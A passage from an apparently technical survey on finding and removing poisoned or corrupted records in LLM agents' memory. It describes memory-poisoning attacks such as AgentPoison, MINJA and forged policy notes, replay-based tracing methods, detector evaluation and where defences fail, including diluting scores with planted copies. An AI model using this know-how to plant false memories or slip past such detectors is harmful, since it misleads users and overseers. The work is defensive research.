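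An operator can limit how much any one account contributes to a score and give more weight to results that users can't control, such as finance reviews. The limit won't help much if an attacker can open many accounts. If the log includes the source of each result, the operator can at least remove a dishonest account's feedback and recalculate the scores.

### Which scores have faced an attacker

Most of this work aims to improve performance, and none of the following results shows whether a score would catch a planted record. Xiong and colleagues studied the agents' own errors and included no attacker. Simsek found in a simulation that choosing records partly by their scores didn't lock in early mistakes, but lists deliberate skewing of the results as untested. MemQ reports gains on eight benchmarks of task performance. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which improves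 an agent by continually revising the context it works from, reports its standing on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM, a defence that includes an outcome score, against attacks. On EHRAgent with GPT-5.4-mini, it cut AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate from 100% to 2.14%. But DREAM relies mainly on how records respond to small random changes in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that similarity search uses. It gives less weight to records that respond unusually. With those changes set to zero, the attack succeeded 99.47% of the time. The published tests never remove the outcome score alone, so they don't measure its contribution.

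DREAM's scoring formula also has a weakness against attackers. It divides the credit for a success among the retrieved records according to how well each matched the request, but gives them all zero for a failure. A planted record that an attacker has tuned to match certain requests would get the largest share whenever a harmful task counts as a success. Because the shares add up to one, four equally matched records could each score at most 0.25 even if every task succeeded, and DREAM requires a score above 0.5 before it restores a record's weight.

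*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that several agents can share. The system gives a "Bayesian trust score" to each agent that writes records, not to the records themselves. An agent gains trust for verified recalls, consistent writes and a "low error rate", and loses it for contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity. None of these is clearly a task result, though the error rate, which the paper doesn't define, comes closest. A summariser that usually behaves well could write the 45-day note and keep its high score while finance repeatedly reversed refunds.

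SuperLocalMemory collects feedback on which records agents and users find useful, but a separate component uses it to order search results. An agent's report that it used a record counts as positive feedback, even though an agent misled by a false record would send the same report. In a simulated attack, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began adding material that contradicted existing content. Its trust score fell to 0.249, below the system's 0.3 threshold for blocking writes. The test didn't cover plausible false records on new subjects, which would contradict nothing in memory.

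## Tracing a failure back to the records that caused it

A running score may not flag a record until the record has been used dozens of times. After a single serious failure, an operator can find the records that caused it sooner by rerunning the task with parts of memory removed.

### Is memory at fault?

The agent may have approved the day-40 refund because of the false note, or because the model misread a correct policy. The comparison with and without memory that *RegimeCouncil* uses for scoring can also distinguish these two causes. If the agent still approves the refund with an empty memory, the fault is in the model, its instructions or its tools.

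Investigators who only read the logs can easily blame the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, built a company reporting system in which three agents share one memory. They planted a forged document that read like a compliance policy alongside 90 genuine background documents. It led the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports where the rules forbid them. The team then applied three existing methods to 64 such failures, each using a language model to find the cause from the log.

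| Method | Blamed memory (correct) | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Search the log by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Read the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's abstract says that the attribution system confidently attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did so. The undecided verdicts still matter because the team expects an organisation that receives them to retrain the model anyway. Retraining leaves the forged document in memory, so the failure returns. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine memory.

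Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a model that is itself inclined to break the rule. The proof covers only evidence that looks the same in both cases. Emptying the memory would help tell the two apart, because a model trained to print identifiers would keep printing them, while a sound model would usually stop. The team made this comparison when preparing its 70 test cases and excluded five in which the model included the identifier just as often without the forged document.

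Even when memory contributed to a failure, the record may be correct and the agent may have misused it. In *MemSyco-Bench*, 61–62% of the errors across three memory systems came after the agent had retrieved the memory it needed. Deleting a record would not fix those errors. Failures caused by a record that never reached memory need a different check. A testing tool called *MemAudit*, unrelated to the auditing method of the same name described below, looks for facts about a simulated user that a memory system should have kept. It counts a missing fact as a memory failure only if the task required the fact and the conversation contained enough evidence to recover it.

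### Influence that a text filter misses

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, the study of paired hostile and constructive discussions, Wang and colleagues scored every summary and every reply with a toxicity classifier that runs from 0 to 1. They counted a summary $M$ as clean if its score was below a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, then compared the replies that followed clean summaries:

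$$\text{gap}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\text{tox(reply)} \mid \text{tox}(M)<\tau,\ \text{hostile}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{tox(reply)} \mid \text{tox}(M)<\tau,\ \text{constructive}]$$

Every summary counted as clean. The summaries' average score was 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one, but the replies averaged 0.141 and 0.001, a gap of 0.140. The paper also reports that at least 99% of the summaries would pass a threshold as low as 0.03. That cannot be right if the average was 0.085, because such a set would average less than 0.035.

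The summary does not account for the whole gap, because each agent also saw the message it was answering. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. These figures come from GPT-4o-mini in unbranched discussions, where each message answered the one before. The gap fell to 0.049 in branching discussions, and it was only 0.015 with Llama 3.1 8B in unbranched ones. The size of the effect in these simulations therefore depends heavily on the model and the setting.

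The team also tried to remove the influence. Rewriting the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086, while redacting hostile messages before the agent summarised them reduced it to 0.0004. An investigator who finds a suspect summary should therefore also examine the messages it summarises.

This kind of comparison replaces material instead of deleting it. For the refund agent, the operator could run the task once with "45 days" in the note and once with "30 days", leaving everything else unchanged. Deleting the note would also remove the agent's only statement of a refund limit, which might change its behaviour for a different reason.

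### The procedure

Once the operator knows that memory contributed, the next task is to find the record.

1. **Fix the memory state.** Load the snapshot from just before the refund and start every run from it. Connect the agent to a test copy of the payment system so that no replay pays anyone.
2. **Recover the retrieved set.** Take it from the log. If the log lacks it, repeat the search on the snapshot.
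3. **Replay the task unchanged.** Several runs show how often the failure recurs.
4. **Replay without each record.** Remove one record, run the task several times, put the record back and move on to the next.
5. **Rank the records** by how much the failure rate falls when each is missing.
6. **Remove the top suspects and replay again.** Include other tasks that need the same records, such as a valid refund on day 20.

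Let $H(R)$ be the share of runs that end in harm when the agent has the retrieved set $R$. The leave-one-out score of record $m$ is

$$L(m) = H(R) - H(R \setminus \{m\})$$

If the agent approves the refund in nine of ten runs with all its records and in two of ten without the 45-day note, the note scores 0.7. Small scores are weak evidence, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. When a failure occurs in about half of all runs, the failure rates in two sets of ten runs will often differ by 0.2 by chance.

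In step 4, the operator can either remove a record from the retrieved set and leave the gap, or delete it from the store and search again, so that another record takes its place. The first version shows what caused this failure, and the second shows what deletion would achieve. If the replacement is another false precedent, the agent will approve the refund anyway and the deleted note will score zero. Gao and colleagues ran both versions on their benchmark of planted records. Removing the planted records from the retrieved set brought the rate of poisoned behaviour below 3% at all three levels of difficulty.

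Ahad and colleagues tested a faster version on their reporting system. It removes records one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and stops when a removal ends the failure. Each verdict is the majority of three runs. The method found the forged document in 21 of 24 scenarios where the failure recurred and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. RAGForensics, a tool that traces attacks by examining content, found none of the forgeries. In the three scenarios the replay method missed, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the removal because the clinical vocabulary already in memory was enough to prompt them.

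Those results come from the sixth run of the experiment, the first to meet all the preset criteria. Between runs, the team increased the number of trials for some models and replaced a borderline forgery. Earlier runs had similar results, with the cause found in 76% to 84% of the 25 attack scenarios and at most one false alarm, compared with 84% and no false alarms in the sixth.

Stopping at the first removal that seems to fix the failure is risky when failures are intermittent. If the agent fails 70% of the time, at least two of three replays will look harmless 22% of the time even if the removal had no effect. The method could then blame a sound record and never reach the false one. Repeating the replay after the removal would usually expose the mistake.

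Methods for tracing failures back to data are older than agents. Reject on Negative Impact (2008) trained a spam filter with and without a new message and discarded the message if including it lowered accuracy. Data Shapley (2019) assigned each training example a share of the model's performance. Poison Forensics (2022) traced an attack on a neural network to its training data by ruling out groups of examples that hadn't contributed to the attack. All three had to train or adjust a model to test the data, whereas an operator can change an agent's memory without training.

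### MemAudit

*MemAudit* automates this procedure for a batch of failures and adds a second score. The first score is a record's leave-one-out score, with harm counted as 1 or 0, summed over all the failures in which the agent retrieved that record. The auditor leaves the store unchanged until it has scored every failure, so deleting one record can't affect the score of the next.

The second score comes from a graph of the whole store. Each record is a node with links to records on similar subjects, and a language model trained to recognise contradictions judges each linked pair. The anomaly score of record $m$ is

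$$A(m) = \sum_{j \in N(m)} w(m,j)\,\text{sim}(m,j)$$

where $N(m)$ is the set of neighbours, $w$ is the strength of the contradiction and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of the two texts. Suppose the 45-day note has three neighbours that give 30 days, each with a similarity of 0.9 and a contradiction of 0.9. The note scores 2.43, and each neighbour scores 0.81 because it contradicts only the note. With three false notes and one true one, the true note would get the highest score.

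*MemAudit* puts both scores on a common scale, marked here with a tilde, and takes a weighted sum:

$$D(m) = \alpha\,\tilde{L}(m) + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{A}(m)$$

The default weight $\alpha$ is 0.6. The auditor removes the records with the highest sums, then runs the tasks again.

#### Tests on MINJA

The researchers tested the method on two versions of the MINJA attack. In the question-answering version, false records teach the agent to give a shifted answer label when a question contains a certain word. In the shopping version, the false records steer customers who want one type of product towards an item the attacker chose, and the attack succeeds only if the agent buys that item. Corrupted records made up 20% of the question-answering store and 15% of the shopping store. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over ten runs.

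| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Leave-one-out only | Graph only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

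Random deletion removed the same number of records as *MemAudit* and hardly helped, so the choice of records mattered. Either score alone did much worse than the two combined.

That combination depends on getting the weight right. With GPT-4o, attack success after the audit changed as follows:

| Weight on leave-one-out | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 46% | 43% | 34% | 0% | 29% | 32% |
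| Shopping | 47.2% | 41% | 36% | 0% | 31% | 48.3% |

A weight of 0.6 was best for every model on both tasks, and changing it to 0.4 or 0.8 raised attack success by at least 12 points. The researchers describe no separate set of tasks for choosing the weight. The zero attack success rates are therefore best treated as results from a well-tuned audit, since an operator with a different store wouldn't know in advance which weight to use.

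The method also stopped working abruptly as the contamination ratio rose.

| Model | Questions, 0.20 | Questions, 0.25 | Shopping, 0.15 | Shopping, 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 60% | 0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 70% | 0% | 86.7% |

The 0% for DeepSeek at a ratio of 0.20 conflicts with the 10% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At the higher ratios, the audit left attack success close to or above its original level on most of these tests. The researchers attribute this to corrupted records that support each other. Removing one record changes little while others remain, and the corrupted records no longer stand out in the graph. For such cases, the researchers suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning the whole store.

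#### What the auditor knew

The paper describes an auditor who doesn't know what the attacker wanted, but its harm test uses that knowledge. In question-answering tasks, a run counts as harmful if the attack's trigger word appears and the answer is one of the labels the attack introduces. In shopping tasks, a run counts as harmful if the agent buys the attacker's chosen product. A real investigator would have to write a test from the failure alone. It is easy to check whether the agent paid after day 30, but much harder to check whether its advice was slanted towards one supplier.

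The test also counts a wrong answer with a normal label as harmless, so emptying the whole memory would probably bring attack success to 0% as well. The attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how many sound records the audit removed, and the paper doesn't report that number.

The researchers ran the attacked agent on a set of tasks, audited the failures, and re-tested the cleaned memory on the same tasks. This shows that the audit can repair failures an operator has already seen, but not whether it would find a second attack with a different trigger, which might not have caused any of those failures.

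### When either of two records is enough

Suppose the agent will approve the day-42 refund if it sees either the 45-day note or the day-40 precedent. The harm for each combination is:

| Records in the prompt | Harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Note only | 1 |
| Precedent only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

When both the note and the precedent are present, removing either one alone leaves the harm at 1. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore zero, although the two records together caused the whole failure.

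The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, avoids this problem. It adds the records one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. If the note comes first, it raises the harm from 0 to 1 and the precedent then adds nothing. If the precedent comes first, the roles are reversed. Each record therefore gets one half. In general, for $K$ retrieved records,

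$$\phi(m) = \sum_{S \subseteq R \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[H(S \cup \{m\}) - H(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the records in $S$ come before $m$ in a random order. The values add up to the total harm the retrieved set causes. An unrelated record, such as the customer's preferred language, gets a value of zero.

In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for any two interchangeable harmful records. Their system first calculates leave-one-out scores, then estimates Shapley values from a sample of random orders. It hides the most harmful record, then the two most harmful, and so on, checking each time whether the task recovers. Hidden records stay in the store because a record that spoils this task may be useful for another. According to the abstract, in tests on ten collections of long dialogues, the system found 85.9%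 of the planted records and recovered 82.3% of the tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than leave-one-out.

An operator can't tell from Shapley values how many records to remove. If the refund required both the note and the precedent, each would again get one half, but removing either one would stop the refund. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure how pairs of records interact, much as Gao and colleagues did for planted records. In this example, the interaction, measured on harm, is -1 when either record alone is enough to cause the refund and +1 when the agent needs both.

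An attacker can also dilute the values by planting copies. If any one of five identical notes is enough to cause the failure, each gets a value of only 0.2, and a fixed cutoff of 0.3 would miss them all. Removing records in order of their values until the failure stops would still work, as long as the operator continues until all five are gone.

### The number of replays

Suppose an operator investigates 50 failures, each with five retrieved records, and repeats every run ten times.

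| Method | Combinations per failure | Total replays |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each record | 5 | 2,500 |
| Leave out each record, and try each alone | 10 | 5,000 |
| Half of all subsets | 16 | 8,000 |
| All subsets | 32 | 16,000 |

The first two rows leave out the unchanged and empty-memory runs, which would add up to 1,000. At 30 seconds each, 2,500 replays would take about 21 hours one after another, and 16,000 would take more than five days.

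Testing each record alone takes little compute and is enough to find both causes in the refund example, since the note and the precedent each cause the failure without the other. It would miss records that cause a failure only in combination, but removing records one at a time would reveal those.

Running half of the subsets is a standard shortcut from the design of experiments. *MemTrial* (2026), a method for deciding when a portfolio agent should trust its memory, uses this shortcut to estimate the effects of four factors from eight combinations instead of 16. Each estimate equals the factor's Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but weights every subset equally, if certain joint effects of three factors are negligible. A group of interchangeable false records can violate that kind of condition, so the shortcut is least reliable where leave-one-out also fails.

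Sampling becomes worthwhile with larger retrieved sets. The error bound that Yang and colleagues give for their estimate is

$$\Pr(\text{any error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2K\exp\left(-\frac{L\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

where $L$ is now the number of random orders. For 20 records and errors below 0.2 with 95% confidence, 335 orders are enough, or at most about 6,700 combinations. Testing every subset would take more than a million. With only five records, the same bound asks for 265 orders, so it is simpler to run all 32 subsets.

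Most failures won't need the full calculation. The operator can start with the empty-memory test and leave-one-out. If emptying memory stops the failure but no single removal does, several records can probably each cause it alone, and the full calculation is worth the extra runs.

### Why the log can't replace replay

Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that when an agent always retrieves the same number of records, an operator can't estimate each record's effect from the log without replays, even with thousands of logged tasks.

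Suppose the agent retrieves five records for every task, and each record adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. If we raise the estimated value of every record by 0.1 and lower the baseline (the expected result with no records) by 0.5, the changes cancel out and every prediction stays the same. So the log fits both sets of values equally well, however many tasks it contains. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks and found none that determined the value of even one record.

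The log can still show differences between records, which may be enough to rank the suspect records unless the agent always retrieved them together. Replay avoids both problems because the investigator chooses which records the agent sees.

Varying the number of retrieved records makes the log more informative. Behnam's method does this and also adds relevant records that the agent has seldom retrieved. On one set of questions, it raised the share of records whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that set and rose by 2.7 points on another. An operator could accept such a drop in accuracy on routine requests and still use replay for serious failures.

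### Finding where the error entered

Replay identifies the records that caused the agent to act, but the original error may have occurred earlier. If the precedent alone caused the latest refund, deleting it would leave the 45-day note, which could lead to another. *MemTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing errors in memory systems, therefore scores a method on whether it identifies the type of error and the exact operation that introduced it.

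When a trusted history exists, the operator can find that operation without running the agent again. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies agents that keep notes on what they are allowed to do. The researchers compared the saved memory after each block of a session with a correct ledger of permissions at that point. They traced each failure to the first block after which the memory allowed a request that the ledger didn't, as long as the error lasted to the end of the session. In runs where the agent read back its own notes, judges attributed 271 of 280 failures to the agent treating its own past action as approval. The day-40 precedent is the same kind of mistake. For refunds, dated versions of the policy page could serve as the ledger.

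Deleting the faulty records may also leave their influence in open sessions. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) compared several ways to remove a planted fact from an agent mid-session. Deleting only the stored record left most of the contamination in place, because the session still contained text based on that record. Selective replay, which regenerates the affected parts of the session, removed the contamination. After deleting the 45-day note and its precedents, the operator should therefore restart any open refund conversations or rebuild them by selective replay.

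## Testing a detector

Before relying on any of these checks or scores, an operator needs to know how many corrupted records it finds and how many sound ones it flags by mistake. A test that measures both has six steps:

1. Define what counts as a corrupted record.
2. Build a store in which the tester knows the status of every record.
3. Choose the contamination ratio.
4. Set the detector's threshold on clean data.
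5. Run the detector on records that played no part in setting it up.
6. Report the errors record by record.

### Which records are corrupted?

Records that the tester plants are the easiest to label. A tester who adds "The refund window is 45 days" to the memory of a company's agent knows that the record is false if the company has a 30-day policy. Even these labels need checking. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 test cases of manipulated memory and had two reviewers inspect each one. The reviewers agreed on 97.0% of their judgments, and the team had to rebuild 48 cases.

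Some of those cases contain no false record to label. An attacker in the benchmark can write false content directly or supply fabricated experiences, but can also use only genuine ones, by controlling which situations they come from, which of them the agent keeps, or the order in which it learns from them. For example, a support agent may learn from real cases that merging duplicate tickets works well, then merge tickets that don't belong together.

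Whether such a memory does harm depends on the task. In the cases that skew the range of situations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted correctly on 99.4% of requests that met the conditions where the learned action works, but on only 26.7% of requests that didn't. A single label for that memory would be wrong for one group of requests, so the tester has to label a record together with the task that uses it.

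Labels may also need a date. In an example from *MemSecBench*, an agent reads a supplier document on 30 May and stores its payment procedure without noting that the procedure is valid only until 30 June. On 13 July the agent follows the stored procedure and sends an invoice payment to an obsolete account. Testers could reasonably label this record differently in June and in July.

### Errors that nobody planted

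*HaluMem* comes close to providing naturally occurring memory errors, because the memory system makes the errors itself, although the conversations are artificial. The researchers annotated the conversations with the facts that memory should hold, the old and new versions of facts that change, and the correct answers to 3,467 questions. After every session, they compare the system's records with these annotations to determine whether an error arose when the system extracted a fact, updated it or answered from it. In one example, a user says they are reconsidering their dislike of parrots because they have become fascinated by them, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots".

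A tester could run a memory system on these conversations, label each stored record by comparing it with the annotations, and then see which ones a detector flags. This would cover many ordinary errors but not omissions, because a detector that judges records can't flag one that doesn't exist. A person or a model also has to decide whether a paraphrase matches the annotation.

The annotations cover facts about users, their relationships and events in their lives. They don't indicate whether a false fact would spoil a particular task, or cover lessons that an agent draws from its own work. To label a lesson such as "reorder the steps and try again", a tester would need to replay tasks with and without the record and use the difference in results.

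### Building the store

A detector can score well because the planted records differ from the sound ones in a way that real errors wouldn't. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a set of slides from an ICML workshop, presents a defence whose first stage uses only the retrieved records' metadata. It checks whether the records share a writer, carry the same context tag and date from about the same time. In the worked example, one writer adds three false records within four seconds, and the fourth record is an old encyclopedia entry.

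This first stage alone caught 99% of the poisoned batches. But the defence's threat model defines a coordinated attack by the same three features, so the test mainly shows that the stage can recognise attacks of that form. In ordinary use, an agent's summariser may write several correct notes about one order within a minute. The clean half of the test needs to include batches like that, correct exceptions and genuine policy changes. Otherwise the measured false-positive rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

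The tester also has to check that the planted content reached memory. MemSecBench puts it in documents and instructions and lets the agent decide what to write. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the harmful content persisted in 84.2% of cases. In the other 15.8% there was nothing in memory to detect, so those cases shouldn't count as hits or misses. Inserting records directly avoids this problem but skips the rewriting an agent does before saving, so the detector is tested on text that the agent might never have produced.

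### How the contamination ratio changes precision

Suppose a detector flags 95% of corrupted records and 5% of sound ones. If $\pi$ is the contamination ratio, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Contamination ratio | Flags per 10,000 records | Of those, correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |
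| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 or 10 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A test on a store where half the records are false, as in ConsistencyGate's test, can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in a store where errors are rare.

The MemShield test used 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches in each of its 48 configurations. The full defence caught 99% of the poisoned batches and flagged 9.6% of the clean ones. At those rates, about 95% of its flags would be correct if two-thirds of the batches were poisoned, as in the test, but only about 9% would be correct if 1% were poisoned.

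If 1% of records are corrupted, a detector with a 95% detection rate needs a false-positive rate below about 1% for most of its flags to be right. For nine flags in ten to be right, the false-positive rate must be no higher than about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes many clean records. Even if a detector flags none of 30 clean records, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean records with no false positives.

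Recall is even harder to measure in a real store, because nobody knows which errors the detector missed. In the 1% row, reviewers could check all 590 flags and find the 95 correct ones. The five missed records would be among the other 9,410, and a random sample of 500 of those would usually include none of the five. Testers can estimate recall by planting a few known errors, but the estimate applies only to errors that resemble the planted ones.

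A report on a detector that runs at retrieval should also give the contamination ratio of the retrieved sets, which can be far higher than that of the whole store.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the tester has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. Choosing the threshold that gives the best results on the test data will make the detector look better than it is. A safer method is to score only clean examples and set the threshold so that few of them exceed it.

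Deshmukh and colleagues do this for the second stage of their defence, in which a language model gives the probability that each retrieved record is malicious. The batch's score is the highest of these probabilities. They use 30 clean examples and aim for a false-positive rate of 5%, and their slides give an upper bound of

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1} = 0.05 + \frac{1}{31} \approx 8.2\%$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $N$ the number of clean examples.

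When the 30 clean scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 95th percentile, after rounding up, is the 29th score. A new clean batch's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 31 positions before, between or after those scores. Two of the positions are above the 29th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/31, or 6.5%. The extra 1/31 in the bound allows for rounding, which matters less with more examples. With 200 clean examples, the bound would be 5.5%.

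This argument holds for any model, but only if new clean batches resemble the ones used to set the threshold. New batches may differ if the operator changes how the agent searches memory. For example, the false-positive rate of the email detector that read only tool names rose sharply with a different search tool.

The bound also holds only on average over possible sets of clean examples. If the threshold is the 29th of 30 scores, about 18% of such sets will give an actual false-positive rate above 10%. In the MemShield test, the measured rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 configurations. This is consistent with the bound, which covers only the model's judgments, because the first stage also raises false alarms. Each configuration also had only 30 clean test batches, so four false alarms were enough to exceed 10%.

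A detector can meet a bound on false alarms and still miss many corrupted records. One of the four models, Mistral-7B, rated nearly all records as malicious, including clean ones. The threshold therefore rose to 1.0, the highest possible score, and the judge met the bound by flagging nothing, which gave it a recall of zero. The Llama 70B judge had a recall of only 31%.

With 30 clean examples, the lowest false-alarm rate that this method can guarantee is 1/31, or 3.2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes at least 999 examples. It is hard to ensure that the examples are clean when they come from a deployed agent's memory. If 2% of the store is corrupted, a random set of 30 records has a 45% chance of including at least one corrupted record. If that record gets a high score, it can raise the threshold enough that the detector misses similar ones.

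### What four benchmarks measure

Four recent benchmarks test agents with corrupted memory. None was designed to measure whether a detector picks out the right records.

| Benchmark | What the testers plant | What they score | Benign contamination | Record-level detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MemSecBench* | Harmful content in 310 cases, which the agent itself writes to memory | Whether it persists, whether the agent recalls it and acts on it, and whether the agent can remove it | No | No, but it checks whether a repair removes the harmful content and keeps required memories |
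| MPBench, by Dash and colleagues | Six kinds of attack in outside content, through four ways of writing to memory | Attack success, 50.46% on average | No, only an outside attacker | No, it tests defences against prompt injection |
| MemForm, by Pan and colleagues | False content or experiences, or a skewed choice or order of genuine ones | Attack success and errors with clean memory | No, although three of the five kinds use only genuine experiences | Partly, through how often a defence removes or changes records |
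| AgentCanary | False facts, harmful rules or triggers already in memory | Safe outcome, awareness of the attack, and usefulness | No false records without an attacker, but a separate group of tasks covers the agent's own failures | No, it scores awareness during the whole run |

MemSecBench's repair stage comes closest to testing record-level detection. The agent gets the same neutral instruction in every case and isn't told what to remove. A repair succeeds only if the agent removes or corrects the harmful content and keeps every required sound memory that was still there. Agents managed this in 56.1% of the cases where the harmful content had persisted. The score doesn't distinguish agents that miss the harmful content from agents that remove too much. The stage also starts only from poisoned memory, so it can't show how often an agent would damage clean memory.

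The verdicts contain errors. A language model judged six of the seven checks in MemSecBench. On a sample of 500 results, it agreed with one human annotator 90.6% of the time and with another 91.8% of the time. These overall rates don't show whether the model misjudges successes as often as failures.

Some of the six kinds of attack in MPBench are easier to spot than others. An explicit order to remember something leaves clear signs in the text, while a false fact or a fabricated record of past success may look ordinary. An average across all six could hide a complete failure on the less obvious kinds, so a report should give results for each kind.

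MemForm counts a request only if the agent answers it correctly both with no memory and with clean memory. This makes it easier to attribute a wrong answer to the manipulation, but it leaves out tasks that can't be done without memory. For example, an agent that knows its company's refund limit only from a stored note would usually fail the no-memory run, so the benchmark would exclude the request.

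*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of tasks with no attacker, called intrinsic failures. These cover mistakes that agents make on ambiguous or high-stakes tasks. Benign contamination is different because the agent may reason well from a record that is false.

### Why fewer successful attacks can mislead

A defence can lower the attack success rate without finding the planted records. It might remove so many records that some planted ones disappear by chance, or it might make the agent generally more cautious. Li and colleagues found that agents with safe outcomes often failed to recognise the attack.

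One of the defences tested in the memory-repair paper by Liu and colleagues is a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, the filter cut AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate from 100% to 18.18% with GPT-5.4-mini. But the agent still retrieved planted records on every targeted task. A test that measured only end-to-end success would make it seem that the filter had removed most of these records.

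A tester can count how many planted and sound records the defence removes. The tester can also compare the defence with removing the same number of records at random, as in the MemAudit tests. The test should include new tasks, because MemAudit's results came from the same tasks it had used to find the records.

### Other teams' tests of A-MemGuard

#### The MemForm test

Pan and colleagues had to adapt A-MemGuard because their agent has no separate records to compare when a request arrives. The agent condenses its experiences into a single policy of at most 120 words and doesn't access the originals again. They therefore compared the experiences used to produce the policy. The adapted defence quarantined those that diverged from the rest, turned them into warnings, and gave the agent the relevant warnings with each request. GPT-5.4-nano made the judgments.

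The table gives attack success rates on multiple-choice tasks, without the defence and then with it.

| Manipulation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False content written directly | 31.7% → 31.7% | 20.4% → 20.4% |
| Fabricated experiences | 66.2% → 63.9% | 19.1% → 30.7% |
| Skewed range of situations | 70.4% → 66.1% | 46.9% → 46.3% |
| Skewed choice of experiences | 68.9% → 69.9% | 52.4% → 55.4% |
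| Skewed order | 56.8% → 21.4% | 37.1% → 14.2% |
| Average | 58.8% → 50.6% | 35.2% → 33.4% |

The adapted defence helped much only against the last kind of manipulation. The first row doesn't change because the memory there is a single record with nothing to compare it to, so the defence always skipped the check. With Claude, the defence made fabricated experiences more effective. When memory was clean, the defence also caused errors on 2.4% of requests for DeepSeek and 5.2% for Claude. The undefended agent had answered all of those requests correctly.

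The fabricated experiences were a hard test for any method that follows the majority. A typical poisoned history had four records, three of them forged, so the one genuine record disagreed with the rest. The result therefore confirms that A-MemGuard needs most records to be genuine, but it is little evidence of how the method handles attacks that plant only a few records.

The team also counted how often A-MemGuard quarantined records, using DeepSeek as the agent.

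| Manipulation | Clean histories | Poisoned histories |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated experiences | 26.82% | 16.20% |
| Skewed range of situations | 46.49% | 17.94% |
| Skewed choice of experiences | 26.74% | 16.49% |
| Skewed order | 34.05% | 28.71% |

The defence quarantined a larger share of the clean histories than of the poisoned ones in every row. Pan and colleagues suggest that clean histories can contain varied experiences that lead to different conclusions, while poisoned ones may be consistent. These figures don't show which records the defence removed from a poisoned history, so they don't give its precision or recall.

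The last row matters most for interpreting attack success. In it, the clean and poisoned histories contain the same genuine experiences in a different order, so there was no corrupted record to find. The defence still cut attack success by more than 35 points. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps because the warnings changed how the agent weighed its policy.

#### The memory-repair test

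Liu and colleagues compared A-MemGuard with their own defence, DREAM. They tested EHRAgent, a health-records agent, on two hospital datasets, eICU and MIMIC-III, and a question-answering agent on StrategyQA. They mention no change to A-MemGuard's method, but they used newer models and don't give the threshold or the number of records compared. These are the results against AgentPoison with DPR retrieval, first without the defence and then with it.

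| Data and model | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success end to end | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% → 74.87% | 100% → 65.24% | 70.83% → 73.85% |
| eICU, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 85.56% | 62.50% → 11.76% | 45.83% → 71.12% |
| MIMIC-III, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% → 29.09% | 100% → 12.12% | 54.55% → 53.94% |
| MIMIC-III, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 36.36% | 37.50% → 3.60% | 37.50% → 52.58% |
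| StrategyQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% → 5.00% | 60.00% → 7.00% | 26.20% → 47.00% |
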